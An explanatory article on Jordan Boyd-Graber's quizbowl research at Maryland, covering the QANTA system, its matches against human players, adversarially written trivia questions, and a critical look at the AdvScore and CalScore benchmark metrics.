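# Jordan Boyd-Graber's adversarial question answering research at the University of Maryland

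## What is quizbowl, and why does Boyd-Graber test computers with it?

Jordan Boyd-Graber is a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland who works on natural language processing, the study of how to get computers to handle human language. According to *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a feature in the university's magazine, he has played quizbowl, a team trivia game, since high school, and he and his students have been developing a system to play it for nearly 15 years. The system is called QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity"). He recently joined Nanyang Technological University in Singapore but remains active at Maryland, according to *Jordan Boyd-Graber*, his profile at the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS).

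Researchers who build question-answering programs usually test them on a fixed list of questions with known answers and rank the programs by how many they get right. Boyd-Graber instead takes his questions and much of his method from trivia tournaments, and he has the programs compete against expert human players. In some of this work, question writers deliberately try to stump the computer. In the most recent work, people and AI systems play on the same team.

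### One question, clue by clue

In quizbowl, a moderator reads questions aloud to two teams. The main kind of question is the tossup, which either team can answer. It is several sentences long, and its clues go from hardest to easiest. Any player may buzz to interrupt the moderator and commit to an answer. The team that answers a tossup correctly then gets a bonus, a three-part question that its members answer together.

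*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the long paper in which Boyd-Graber's group makes its case for the game, opens with a tossup whose answer is *The Magic Flute*. The first sentence describes the librettist, who at the premiere played a character whose dying wish is a glass of wine. To answer at this point, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played Papageno, and the question gives neither name. In the second clue, the same character rings bells to summon his love. In the third, a man who claims to have killed a serpent has his mouth padlocked for lying. The fourth sentence names Tamino and mentions the tests he must undergo, which is enough for most people who have seen the opera. The last sentence asks, for 10 points, for the Mozart opera whose title refers to an enchanted woodwind instrument, and anyone with a passing knowledge of *The Magic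 Flute* can answer by then.

The opening clue is also hard for a computer because Wikipedia mentions Papageno's glass of wine in one passage and Schikaneder's performance in another, and the system has to connect the two. Even the final clue involves some wordplay, since the system must infer "magic flute" from "enchanted woodwind".

A right answer earns 10 points. A team that interrupts with a wrong answer loses 5 points and cannot buzz again on that question, so its opponents can wait to hear the rest before answering. Many tournaments award 15 or 20 points for very early answers, according to the *Concise Rules of Tossup/Bonus Quizbowl* from PACE, one of the American organizations that run championships. PACE itself does not deduct points for wrong interruptions, and formats that do deduct them stop once the moderator has read the whole question.

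### When is a buzz worth it?

Suppose a player has an answer in mind and gives it a probability *p* of being right. If we ignore the other team, a buzz earns 10 points with probability *p* and loses 5 with probability 1 − *p*. Its average value is 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 5, which is positive when *p* is above one third. If the only choice were between buzzing now and never answering, a player who was 40% sure should buzz.

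An opponent changes this calculation considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that a wrong buzz may lose a team another 10 points, because the other team can now wait for the easy clues. Against a competent team, a wrong buzz therefore lowers the lead by 15 points. If the opponents are about to buzz with the right answer, staying quiet lowers it by 10, so buzzing is better when 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) is above −10, where *p* is the player's chance of being right. That means buzzing whenever *p* is above one fifth. Against a team that has never heard of the opera, there is more reason to wait. A player who is certain to get the answer by the last sentence can wait and collect the full 10 points, which is more than any doubtful early buzz is worth. An all-knowing player would sometimes hold back a correct answer to let the opponent buzz wrongly, gaining from both the opponent's penalty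 and their own correct answer.

Each of these sums needs a value for *p*, which the player has to supply. This is the player's confidence, the probability that a person or a system gives to its own answer being right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a player is well calibrated, the answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* explains it with weather forecasts: over many days, it should rain on 70% of those with a 70% forecast of rain. A player can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who is right one time in three, and always puts the chance at one in three, is perfectly calibrated and would exactly break even at the standard stakes.

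QANTA's design lets researchers measure how much a system gains from judging accurately whether it knows the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues built it in two parts: a guesser that produces a ranked list of answers after each new word, and a buzzer that decides whether to commit to the top one. They then tested different buzzers with the same guesser, using records of online play to estimate the chance of beating an average human player to a question. The simplest buzzer, which committed as soon as the guesser's probability for an answer passed a set threshold, had about a 1% chance. A trained buzzer that also used the gaps between the top ten scores and whether the leading guess kept changing reached 30%, and a perfect one would have reached 50%. The simplest buzzer committed far too early because the neural network's scores were well above its real chance of being right. This result applies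 to the networks of 2019 and does not settle how well today's language models judge whether they know an answer.

### Why interruption separates players

*Jeopardy!*, the American television quiz, is the natural comparison because IBM's Watson system beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on it in 2011. Contestants may buzz only after the host has finished reading, and pressing too soon locks them out for a fraction of a second. When several contestants know the answer, the fastest one gets the points. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, while Jennings and Rutter had to watch for a light. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think the format rewards reflexes almost as much as knowledge.

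A tossup mostly removes that problem. If one player buzzes after the first sentence and another needs the fourth, a single question is enough to show that the first player knew more about the subject. If players could answer only at the end, both would be marked right. This matters because strong players can answer nearly every tossup by the end, and quizbowl writers consider it their own failure when nobody answers one.

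The same paper's results show what an end-of-question score can hide. On questions from championship tournaments, a retrieval model, which answers by finding stored text that shares words with the question, got 54.5% right after the full text. A neural network built on the language model BERT averaged 48.8%. After the first sentence alone the order flipped, with the retrieval model at 6.2% and BERT at 9.5%. Someone who looked only at finished questions would have picked the retrieval model and never learned that the other system made more of the hard clues. (Neither made much of them. The two systems also tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, and the group took this as a hint that the neural one was largely matching patterns too.)

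The argument does depend on how the questions are written. An easy clue in the first sentence would ruin a tossup, because knowing the harder clues after it would give a player no advantage.

### What trivia writers know about tests

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019) extend the argument beyond quizbowl in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*. They argue that any researcher who publishes a set of questions and a ranking of systems is running a trivia tournament, and is usually ignoring what trivia people have learned about running one fairly.

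Much of what trivia people have learned concerns ambiguity. A careful writer thinks of the wrong answers that would fit a clue and rules them out. One tossup about Gregory House, the television doctor, gives his address as 221B and immediately adds that he is not Sherlock Holmes. By contrast, a question in Natural Questions, a research dataset of real search queries, asks what year the US hockey team won the Olympics, and the accepted answers are 1960 and 1980. The women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. A system that answers 1998 is marked wrong because the accepted answers assume men's ice hockey, which the question doesn't specify.

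Quizbowl writers also list which variant answers the moderator should accept, and players can protest a ruling. Researchers mostly score a system's answers by comparing strings of text. One research dataset, made from old *Jeopardy!* clues, lists "Mark Twain" as the answer to a question for which "Samuel Clemens" is just as good. To see how much this matters, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger took two systems that were almost four points apart near the top of the ranking on SQuAD, a popular reading test. They read 100 of the cases where the higher-ranked system had beaten the other. In 56 of them the two answers were essentially the same, and in another 12 the answer key had left out a correct alternative or the question itself was bad, so about two thirds of the wins in the sample did not reflect a better answer.

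Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's other lesson is that questions should separate strong players from weak ones. A question that every system gets right, or that every system misses, doesn't help rank them. The useful questions are those a system has roughly an even chance of answering. In their simulation, telling two systems apart with 95% confidence took 2,500 questions if all were useful, but 15,000 if three quarters were too easy, too hard or wrongly marked. Marking errors tend to fall on the harder questions, which are the ones that decide the ranking, so tournament editors check and polish those first. Quizbowl has a further advantage because each tossup offers a new chance to separate the players after every word. They put its share of useful questions at close to 100%, though that figure is based more on the structure of the game than on any count.

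### Isn't this just trivia?

A trivia writer might describe an opera through obscure facts while already knowing its name, which people who consult a computer do not usually do. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that trivia questions are fake in this sense, but reply that final exams are too, since the examiner knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student does. They also accept that real users ask vague questions and that systems must handle them. But a dataset that picks one reading of a vague question without saying so rewards whichever system happens to pick the same reading, so it does not test whether systems can handle vagueness.

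This reply does not fully answer the objection that quizbowl is narrow. The QANTA questions lean toward American and European literature and history, and the vast majority of their answers have their own Wikipedia pages. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger acknowledge that the trivia community does not understand what ordinary people need from a search, but it does know how to establish that one player is better than another.

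Boyd-Graber's own defense of quizbowl relies more on its value as a test of confidence. Carroll reports that he ironically calls it a "silly game" but hopes it can help people work out when to hand a decision to a machine. He told Maryland Today that in medicine, a system that can judge how likely it is to be wrong would be safer than one that cannot. This is a good reason to measure calibration, and quizbowl measures it well. But Rodriguez and colleagues themselves cite evidence that calibration often fails to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question, so a program that does well on tossups would still need testing on medical cases.

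### The matches

The group published its first paper on a quizbowl system in 2012. Around the same time, the researchers launched a website where people could play old questions. When they took it down, players revived it from the open source code, and the revived site later supplied 3.9 million records of human play for training and testing. Iyyer, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2014) introduced a neural network called QANTA, designed for clues that contain few telltale words.

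QANTA played its first public match in 2015, at a national high school championship in Chicago. It tied a team of tournament organizers 200–200, and the tie stood because the software could not handle tiebreakers. On October 2 of that year, QANTA beat Ken Jennings 300 to 160 in Seattle. Brachfeld (2015) reported in *Computerized Question-Answering System Built by UMD, UC Boulder Bests “Jeopardy!” Champion* that the code had hardly changed since Chicago and that the improvement came mostly from more training data. QANTA took the first seven questions. The last question asked for a Dutch physicist, and QANTA answered "natural rubber", according to Maryland Today's *What Is … a “Jeopardy!”-worthy Computer*. Jennings named the wrong person.

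After that, humans and computers each won some matches. A human team won 345 to 145 at the 2016 high school championship, and a redesigned QANTA, which used a retrieval model to guess answers, won 260 to 215 at the next one. In 2018 Boyd-Graber still told Maryland Today that computers were "just good memorizers". In May 2019 four *Jeopardy!* champions, Roger Craig, Aaron Lichtig, Kristin Sausville and Monica Thieu, came to Maryland and won 190 to 160. Craig thought his team would have won perhaps 60% of a longer series. Undergraduates built the computer players for that match, however. QANTA's *Competitions*, the project's own history, describes them as less high-powered than the systems in its other matches, so the score is a poor guide to what the best programs of 2019 could do.

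By May 2026 Boyd-Graber no longer thought the contest was close on raw accuracy. He told Carroll that "the computer is now better at answering questions than humans", meaning humans who are good at the game. On a recent set of quizbowl questions from one of his group's studies, the system got 70% right and the people about 55%. Raw accuracy leaves out what the buzzer measures, such as how early a player could have answered and whether the player's confidence was justified. People have done better against computers on questions that experts write to exploit a computer's weaknesses, although computers are catching up on those too.

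## How did human writers trick question-answering systems?

The early clues in a tossup are hard for people but may be easy for a computer. A tossup on *Madama Butterfly*, for example, names the aria "Un Bel Di" in its first sentence. Few people know every aria in every Puccini opera, but a program that has stored old questions and Wikipedia can match the title immediately. The word "martensite" appears only in questions whose answer is steel, so a program can answer them with a single rule.

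In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018; final journal version 2019) tried to collect questions without these shortcuts by asking quizbowl writers for adversarial questions, which people can answer but a computer system cannot. They built a website that showed the writers, after each edit, what a model would answer and why, a method known as human-in-the-loop writing. Earlier researchers had mostly altered existing text automatically, for instance by adding typos or swapping words. When Wallace and colleagues ran an automatic paraphrasing program on quizbowl sentences, only 6 of the 200 results they checked kept all the original information, and one changed Shelley's elegy on the death of Keats into an elegy on the death of Shelley.

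### Writing against a model

The writer chooses an answer and types a question. The page shows the model's top five guesses and updates them as the text changes. If the top guess is correct, it also marks the point in the question where the model first got it right. The page highlights the words that most influenced the guess, so the writer can rewrite them and see whether the guess changes.

Writers tried to make the model answer wrongly, or at least to delay its right answer as long as possible. It is hard to think of a new final clue for an answer as familiar as Australia. Writers had no time limit and could submit a question even if it failed to trick the model.

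The highlighting worked differently for the two models that writers faced. One was a neural network that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, and computes a probability for every possible answer. The obvious way to find out how much a word matters is to delete it, run the network again and see how far the probability falls. Repeating this for every word after every edit would be slow, so the interface used an estimate. If *f* is the network's output for its guess and *v*₁ to *v*₃₀₀ are the numbers in a word's embedding, the word's importance is

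(∂*f*/∂*v*₁)*v*₁ + (∂*f*/∂*v*₂)*v*₂ + … + (∂*f*/∂*v*₃₀₀)*v*₃₀₀.

Each term multiplies one of the numbers by the rate at which *f* changes with it. The sum is roughly how much *f* would fall if all 300 numbers became zero, which is close to removing the word. The estimate is rough because it assumes those rates stay constant all the way to zero.

The other was a retrieval model, which searched old quizbowl questions and Wikipedia pages. Here the interface could simply highlight the matching words.

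Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question on Johannes Brahms. The first draft says that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces that became the basis of his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The model answers correctly as soon as it reaches the word "composer". The writer sees that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The writer also names the theme, "Chorale St. Antoni", and mentions that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it. After these changes, the model incorrectly answers Chopin.

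The writer then adds a second sentence saying that the composer spent the summer in Tutzing and turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn". The title leads the model to answer Brahms again. When the writer translates the title into German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", the model no longer answers correctly. Someone who knows the piece well can still answer after both edits because the facts are the same.

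Some attempts failed. One writer's clue about Huey Long mentioned an endorsement from Charles Coughlin, and the neural model kept answering correctly even after the writer replaced Coughlin's name with "a Catholic priest and radio show host". The writer gave up and submitted the question. In interviews, several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing overused clues. One had used Kraków becoming a free city as a clue for the Congress of Vienna, without realizing that earlier writers had used it so often that the model would recognize it immediately.

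### Could people still answer?

The group collected 1,213 questions from 115 writers in two rounds. Writers aimed 807 of them at the retrieval model and 406 at the neural model, which the group added in the second round.

Current and former college players answered 60 adversarial questions mixed with 60 from a high school national championship, as a check that the adversarial questions were fair. They got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 41.6% of the text remaining, compared with 28.3% on the standard ones, and that difference was significant (*p* = 0.0047).

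The same figures appear in an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2018). At that point the group had only questions aimed at the retrieval model, so this check did not cover the second round. Later live matches did, and people of varying ability found those questions about as hard as ordinary ones.

### How the computers did

Writers had revised their questions until the retrieval model failed, so its score would naturally drop. The group ran a better test with a deep averaging network, which no writer had seen. This simple neural model averages the embeddings of all the words in a question and ignores their order. Given the full text, it got 54.1% of ordinary questions right, but only 32.4% of the adversarial ones from the first round. Its accuracy was around 10% on both kinds during the first quarter of a question. The gap appeared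 in the middle of the question, where most buzzes happen in real matches.

The group also tested the questions on the strongest quizbowl system of the time, which belonged to the Tokyo company Studio Ousia. A high school team had beaten an early version in 2016, Rodriguez and colleagues report, but the system had improved considerably by the end of 2017. In a competition at that year's NIPS machine learning conference, it got 85% of the questions right. The organizers' baseline, the retrieval model that Maryland's writers would later attack, got 55%. Studio Ousia's system then beat six human experts, including the three-time national champion David Farris, by 425 to 200, according to *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) and an email from Boyd-Graber to the competitors (2017). Wallace and colleagues give the score as 475 to 200, which is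 probably a slip.

In June 2018 the Ousia system played a human team of similar strength on 40 first-round adversarial tossups and lost 300 to 30. According to QANTA's history of its competitions, the writers had practiced against a different, weaker system. This makes the result more impressive, though both systems used word matching. Ousia combined neural networks with retrieval scores. Yamada and colleagues had found that after one sentence of an ordinary question, the neural parts alone were right 34% of the time, and adding retrieval raised this to 56%. Clues that defeat word matching would therefore have removed much of the system's early advantage. A single match between different people on different questions is weak evidence, but Ousia was also less accurate on the adversarial questions than on ordinary ones.

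The second event, on December 15, 2018, was much larger. Seven human teams, from high school players to *Jeopardy!* champions, played against computer systems on more than 400 questions aimed at the neural model. According to the organizers' page, *Human-Computer Question Answering Competition at UMD*, the best computer entry was based on BERT and lost to a human team in the playoffs. A team called Rage Against the Machine won the tournament. Wallace and colleagues report that people won every match against a computer, although some weaker teams had close games. These wins alone do not show that the tricks worked, since human teams had also won some earlier matches on ordinary questions.

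Match records show that the Ousia system did well in the first half of ordinary questions, where the clues are hard for people, but struggled in the first half of adversarial ones. People gave most of their answers in the second half of both kinds of question.

### Six kinds of trick

To see what made the questions difficult, Wallace and colleagues read the edit histories of 100 randomly chosen questions and sorted the tricks into six kinds. Some questions used more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

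| Trick | Share | Example clue | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | A "self-inflicted method of death" | Suicide | Arthur Miller |
| New clue | 26% | A critic praises this play for getting the price of eggs right | *The Little Foxes* | Not reported |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | The "I Have a Dream" speech took place at a building dedicated to him | Abraham Lincoln | Martin Luther King Jr. |
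| Combining known clues | 15% | He died at the Battle of the Thames, and his brother was Tenskwatawa | Tecumseh | Battle of Tippecanoe |
| Misleading type of answer | 7% | Editing put him in the film *Contact*, and he played the saxophone on a talk show | Bill Clinton | Don Cheadle |
| Logic or calculation | 5% | 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae | 450 | Battle of Thermopylae |

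In the Tecumseh example, the training questions included the fact that he died at the Battle of the Thames, but in a question whose answer was the battle. A person could use this fact in either direction, but the model had learned to go from the clue to the battle and could not get from the battle back to Tecumseh. The neural model had also answered the clue about Clinton's saxophone correctly before, but when the question opened with a film, it answered with an actor.

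The clearest difference between adversarial and ordinary questions was in the names they used. In ordinary questions, 46% of the names had appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 38% in adversarial ones. The group also checked whether writers had picked obscure answers or used less familiar wording overall, and found little evidence of either. The answer to an adversarial question had appeared in 14.9 training questions on average, against 16.9 for ordinary ones. Slightly more of the two-word phrases in adversarial questions matched training questions with the same answer (8% against 5%).

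### Why did some tricks work on every model?

Questions aimed at the retrieval model also fooled both neural models. Those aimed at one neural model also fooled the other, but the retrieval model answered them almost as well as ordinary questions.

Names probably account for much of this. To beat a word-matching system, a writer has to remove the words that match, and the most revealing are names such as Pohl's. In questions aimed at the retrieval model, the share of familiar names fell to 35%. The neural networks relied on those names too, because they had learned from the same old questions. In questions aimed at the neural model, the share was 44%, almost the ordinary level. Writers had beaten that model by changing the phrasing or adding distractions, which left most of the names in place for the retrieval model to match.

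For example, the neural model could answer a question on Tiananmen Square from a mention of the newspaper *World Economic Herald*, but it stopped responding to that clue when a writer added another about "the history of shaving". The phrase was a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders, from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao. Wallace and colleagues found that retrieval models largely ignore unfamiliar clues like this.

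### Did the systems fail to understand?

In a 2019 University of Maryland press release, *Seeing How Computers ‘Think’ When Answering Questions Can Lead to More Intelligent Machines*, Boyd-Graber claimed that the questions "will reveal if a computer language system is actually reading" and processing language as people do. The organizers of the December event had tried to make this conclusion more reliable by accepting only questions whose answers had come up at least three times in mainstream tournaments. They reasoned that a computer that still got a question wrong had enough information about the answer, so it must have failed to understand the question.

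This reasoning is incomplete because a model can have plenty of data about an answer but none about a particular clue. About a quarter of the sampled questions used new clues, such as an argument about the price of eggs in *The Little Foxes*. A system with no data about that argument is missing a fact. Wallace and Boyd-Graber had left such questions out of their earlier analysis for this reason.

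The neural model's results are an even bigger problem for the claim. A retrieval model that matches words could answer the questions that fooled the network, so they did not require understanding in any demanding sense. The network's failures on them show that it was easy to distract.

A question may also be faulty. In one published example, a writer stopped the model from answering "conic section" by deleting "ellipse" and "parabola" and describing the cone with the formula one third of π*r*² times the height. The model guessed "sphere". But the question calls this the cone's area, when it is actually the volume.

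The examples of Tecumseh and the Spartans are better evidence, because the models had the necessary facts in their training data but failed to combine them. The study makes a good case that the systems of 2018 relied heavily on particular words and were bad at combining facts. It does not support the general conclusion that a system cannot understand language if it misses an adversarial question.

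### Is it a good idea to test models this way?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, a position paper with no experiment, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to adversarial test sets in general. They agree that standard tests had become too easy, but argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful test. Even a nearly perfect model would score zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes.

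They see two further problems. A new model can beat the old one on such a test by making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many, because the test contains only the old model's mistakes. The test also omits skills the old model has mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them.

Maryland's ranking of the neural network and the retrieval model depends partly on which one the writers attacked. The retrieval model looks better on questions aimed at the neural network than it would on questions aimed at itself. The group's best response to this problem is that it also tested systems no writer had targeted, and those systems also did worse on the first-round questions.

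The second problem is less serious for the Maryland questions, because the group did not throw out questions that the model got right, and each question is still a whole tossup on an ordinary quizbowl subject, with easy clues at the end. Bowman and Dahl also distrust tests written by experts, because researchers tend to write about the phenomena they already study. Quizbowl writers are a different kind of expert and have less reason to do this. Bowman and Dahl accept adversarial competitions, in which people try to trick several systems and compare how hard each one is to trick, as long as conventional tests continue. The December event was fairly close to this, except that its writers had worked against a single neural model beforehand.

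Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial questions are good for training models. They took 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers in the first two groups got another 15 cents each time the model answered wrongly, so they could double their pay.

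The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source. Training on adversarial questions mostly helped on other adversarial tests. An earlier team had collected questions to fool RoBERTa, another language model. A RoBERTa model trained on the questions that had fooled BERT got 21.9% of these exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. But training on ordinary questions usually worked better on a broader range of tests. A BERT model trained on them did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them. On a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1%, compared with 23.5% for the model trained on adversarial questions. Training on a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions also tended to work better than training only on those that had fooled the model.

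The writers may have fooled BERT partly by changing what they asked about. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, and writers who noticed this had a financial reason to ask about something else.

These results weaken the case for using Maryland's questions as training material, as the university's press release suggested, though adding 1,213 questions to the roughly 110,000 the models already had would have made little difference. The results matter less for testing, which was the Maryland study's main purpose. Maryland's writers also worked differently. The organizers recommended that they finish a draft elsewhere and then paste it into the interface. Kaushik and colleagues suggest something similar, giving people existing questions to edit so that the model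 has less influence on what they ask. Nobody has run the randomized comparison with quizbowl writers, so it is unclear how much this helped.

Two of the researchers behind that experiment also worked on *Dynabench*, a later website built on the same idea (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). People try to fool a model, see which words influenced its output and have other people check their examples. Researchers then train a stronger model and start another round. In the first two rounds of question answering, about a third of 36,406 attempts produced a confirmed mistake. To avoid tests that fit one model's weaknesses too closely, Kiela and colleagues recommend targeting several models at once and keeping the questions from earlier rounds. They concede that this cannot account for models that do not exist yet. Maryland's 2018 questions have had the same problem, as they are much easier for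 later models.

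## How can a computer be scored against people?

To find out whether an old set of adversarial questions is still useful, researchers have to compare people with newer models. Counting how many of each get a question right doesn't show why a question has a low success rate. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is clear but hard, while "What is a capital of Georgia?" may have an equally low success rate because nobody can tell whether it means the country or the American state.

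In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) separate these cases with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each answerer's skill and each question's difficulty together. The group, which includes Boyd-Graber, uses it to calculate AdvScore, a measure of how much better skilled people do than skilled models.

### Skill and difficulty on one scale

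The method gives every person and every model a skill, β, and every question a difficulty, θ, on the same scale. The chance of a right answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where exp is the exponential function and γ is the question's discriminability, meaning how strongly the chance depends on skill. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Someone one point above it has a 73% chance if γ is 1, and a 95% chance if γ is 3. When γ is close to zero, everyone has about a 50% chance and the answers are no guide to skill. The Georgia question should come out this way.

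A program estimates these numbers by starting with random values and adjusting them until the formula fits the record of who got which question right. A person who does well on questions that separate strong players from weak ones gets a higher skill estimate than someone who gets as many right on questions decided by luck.

### How AdvScore works

For each question,

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability).

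The margin is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly, minus the chance that a skilled model does. The group sets the skilled person's ability at the mean skill of everyone above the human average, and does the same for models. Disagreement is the spread in experts' estimated chances of answering correctly, where experts are people at least one standard deviation above the human average. Discriminability is γ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper writes it as an integral, which simplifies to 1 − exp(−γ).

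Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using ten models, the latest from 2024. They created one of the datasets, AdvQA. FM2 contains claims to mark true or false, and Bamboogle contains questions that require two facts to answer, such as what the capital of the second largest US state is.

| Dataset | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
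| Trick Me | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

The formula gives about 0.14 for Trick Me (0.09 / 1.03 × 1.56) and about 0.30 for AdvQA (0.17 / 1.08 × 1.93). The published scores differ slightly because the group scored each question separately and then averaged the results.

AdvScore is better suited to whole datasets than to single questions. Since γ is always positive, a higher skill means a better chance on every question. Every question in a dataset therefore gets a positive margin if the skilled people have a higher estimated skill than the skilled models, and a negative margin if they have a lower one. One Bamboogle question asks for the founding date of the university where plutonium was discovered. About 45% of people got it right, compared with 17% of models, yet its AdvScore is −0.365. Sung and colleagues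 take this as a sign that raw success rates are misleading. But because the skilled models had a higher estimated skill than the skilled people on Bamboogle, the formula could not have given any of its questions a positive score.

The disagreement term, meant to lower the score of ambiguous questions, does not quite do that either. If γ is near zero, every expert has the same estimated chance of about 50%, so the measured disagreement is also near zero. Such a question still scores low because its margin is near zero too. The penalty mostly affects questions that separate the experts well, though it hardly matters at the values in the table.

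A bigger problem is that different kinds of people answered the two datasets. Some of the human answers to AdvQA came from teams of trivia experts, while those to Bamboogle came from 165 online crowdworkers. Asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one crowdworker replied "No idea". Trivia players would probably have narrowed the models' lead on Bamboogle.

### A new set, and the decline of the old one

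For AdvQA, five writers from the trivia community produced 399 questions in a 2023 competition. Their screen showed the Wikipedia page for the intended answer, the passages that retrieval models found, and answers from two small language models. It also highlighted the words that most influenced those answers, as the Trick Me interface had done. The three writers whose questions earned the highest AdvScores won $500, $250 and $100.

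An expert editor then corrected the questions and threw some out. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts played the rest against models and flagged any that seemed unfair, which left 182. The editors were looking for faults such as a request for Columbus's "most famous" ship, which is a matter of opinion. One question that survived asks who is president of the country represented by the second letter of BRICS. GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of Putin. Another asks which play is left after subtracting four from the group that Barnard and Smith belong to. (They are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, and seven minus four leaves Chekhov's *Three Sisters*.)

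Sung and colleagues also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. Trick Me had the highest score of the four at first, then fell sharply. AdvQA fell the least and had the highest score in 2024. The 2020 scores are not very reliable, because the only model from that year was a retrieval system called DPR. Trick Me's score was still positive in 2024, so skilled people kept some advantage over the skilled models in the sample, which included some fairly small ones.

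*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered Trick Me questions correctly 80% of the time after seeing only 60% of the text. The untargeted neural network in the original study answered only about a third correctly with the full text. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since the questions had been public for years and could have been in GPT-4's training data.

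### Measuring confidence one clue at a time

AdvScore does not use a model's confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model's confidence in it is low or high. In *GRACE*, Boyd-Graber's group returned to tossups to measure the difference. Six writers and ten editors produced 243 tossups using an interface that showed GPT-3.5's answer and confidence after each sentence. The instructions were to keep the model wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence, and the group encouraged clues that led it to a confident wrong answer.

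In 2024, 17 human teams and three language models played 93 matches on these questions, 55 of them between people and a model. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct, a much smaller open model. One tossup asked for Van Gogh's self-portraits. Its first clue described an artist who had used a relative's genetic material to clone his ear, a feature missing from one of these works. GPT-4o buzzed during the second sentence, answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited until the last sentence and answered correctly.

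The group's measure, CalScore, is an error, so lower is better. For one question,

CalScore = 1 − *r*(average of (1 − *h*)*gc*).

The average runs over the clues. At each clue, *c* is the model's confidence in its current answer, from 0 to 1, and *g* is 1 if that answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The share of human teams that have already answered correctly is *h*. Multiplying by 1 − *h* makes early clues count more, because a confident wrong answer is more likely to mislead people who do not yet know the right one. (The paper's counting rule for *h* is slightly different. It divides correct human buzzes so far by all human buzzes so far, so a single correct early buzz would set *h* to 1.)

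Suppose a model sees three clues:

| Clue | *h* | Model's answer | *c* | (1 − *h*)*gc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0.9 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Wrong | 0.7 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Right | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The average of the last column is −0.38. The function *r* converts this from a scale of −1 to 1 into a scale of 0 to 1:

*r*(*x*) ≈ (σ(*x*) − 0.269) / 0.462.

Here σ(*x*) is 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), the same curve that item response theory uses.

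This gives *r*(−0.38) = 0.30, so the error is 0.70. Without the human weighting, the average would be −0.27 and the error 0.64. The weighting raises this model's error because the model was right only on the last clue, when most teams already had the answer.

All six language models the group scored also had a larger error with the weighting than without it. Sung and colleagues conclude that the models are especially badly calibrated compared with people. The larger error doesn't establish this, because the weighting reduces credit more than blame for any model that tends to be wrong early and right late, even if its confidence is well calibrated.

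### Is CalScore a measure of calibration?

CalScore mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is always 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers cancel out to an average of 0. Since *r*(0) is 0.5, its error before weighting is 0.5. To get an error of zero, a model has to be right on every clue and fully confident each time.

It also rewards exaggerated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.7 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.28 on average before weighting, while reporting certainty earns 0.40. When the chance is below 50%, reporting zero is best. A program that reported zero confidence in everything would score 0.5, which is better than all six models, since lower scores are better. GPT-4 came closest with 0.588, using the confidence it stated in words.

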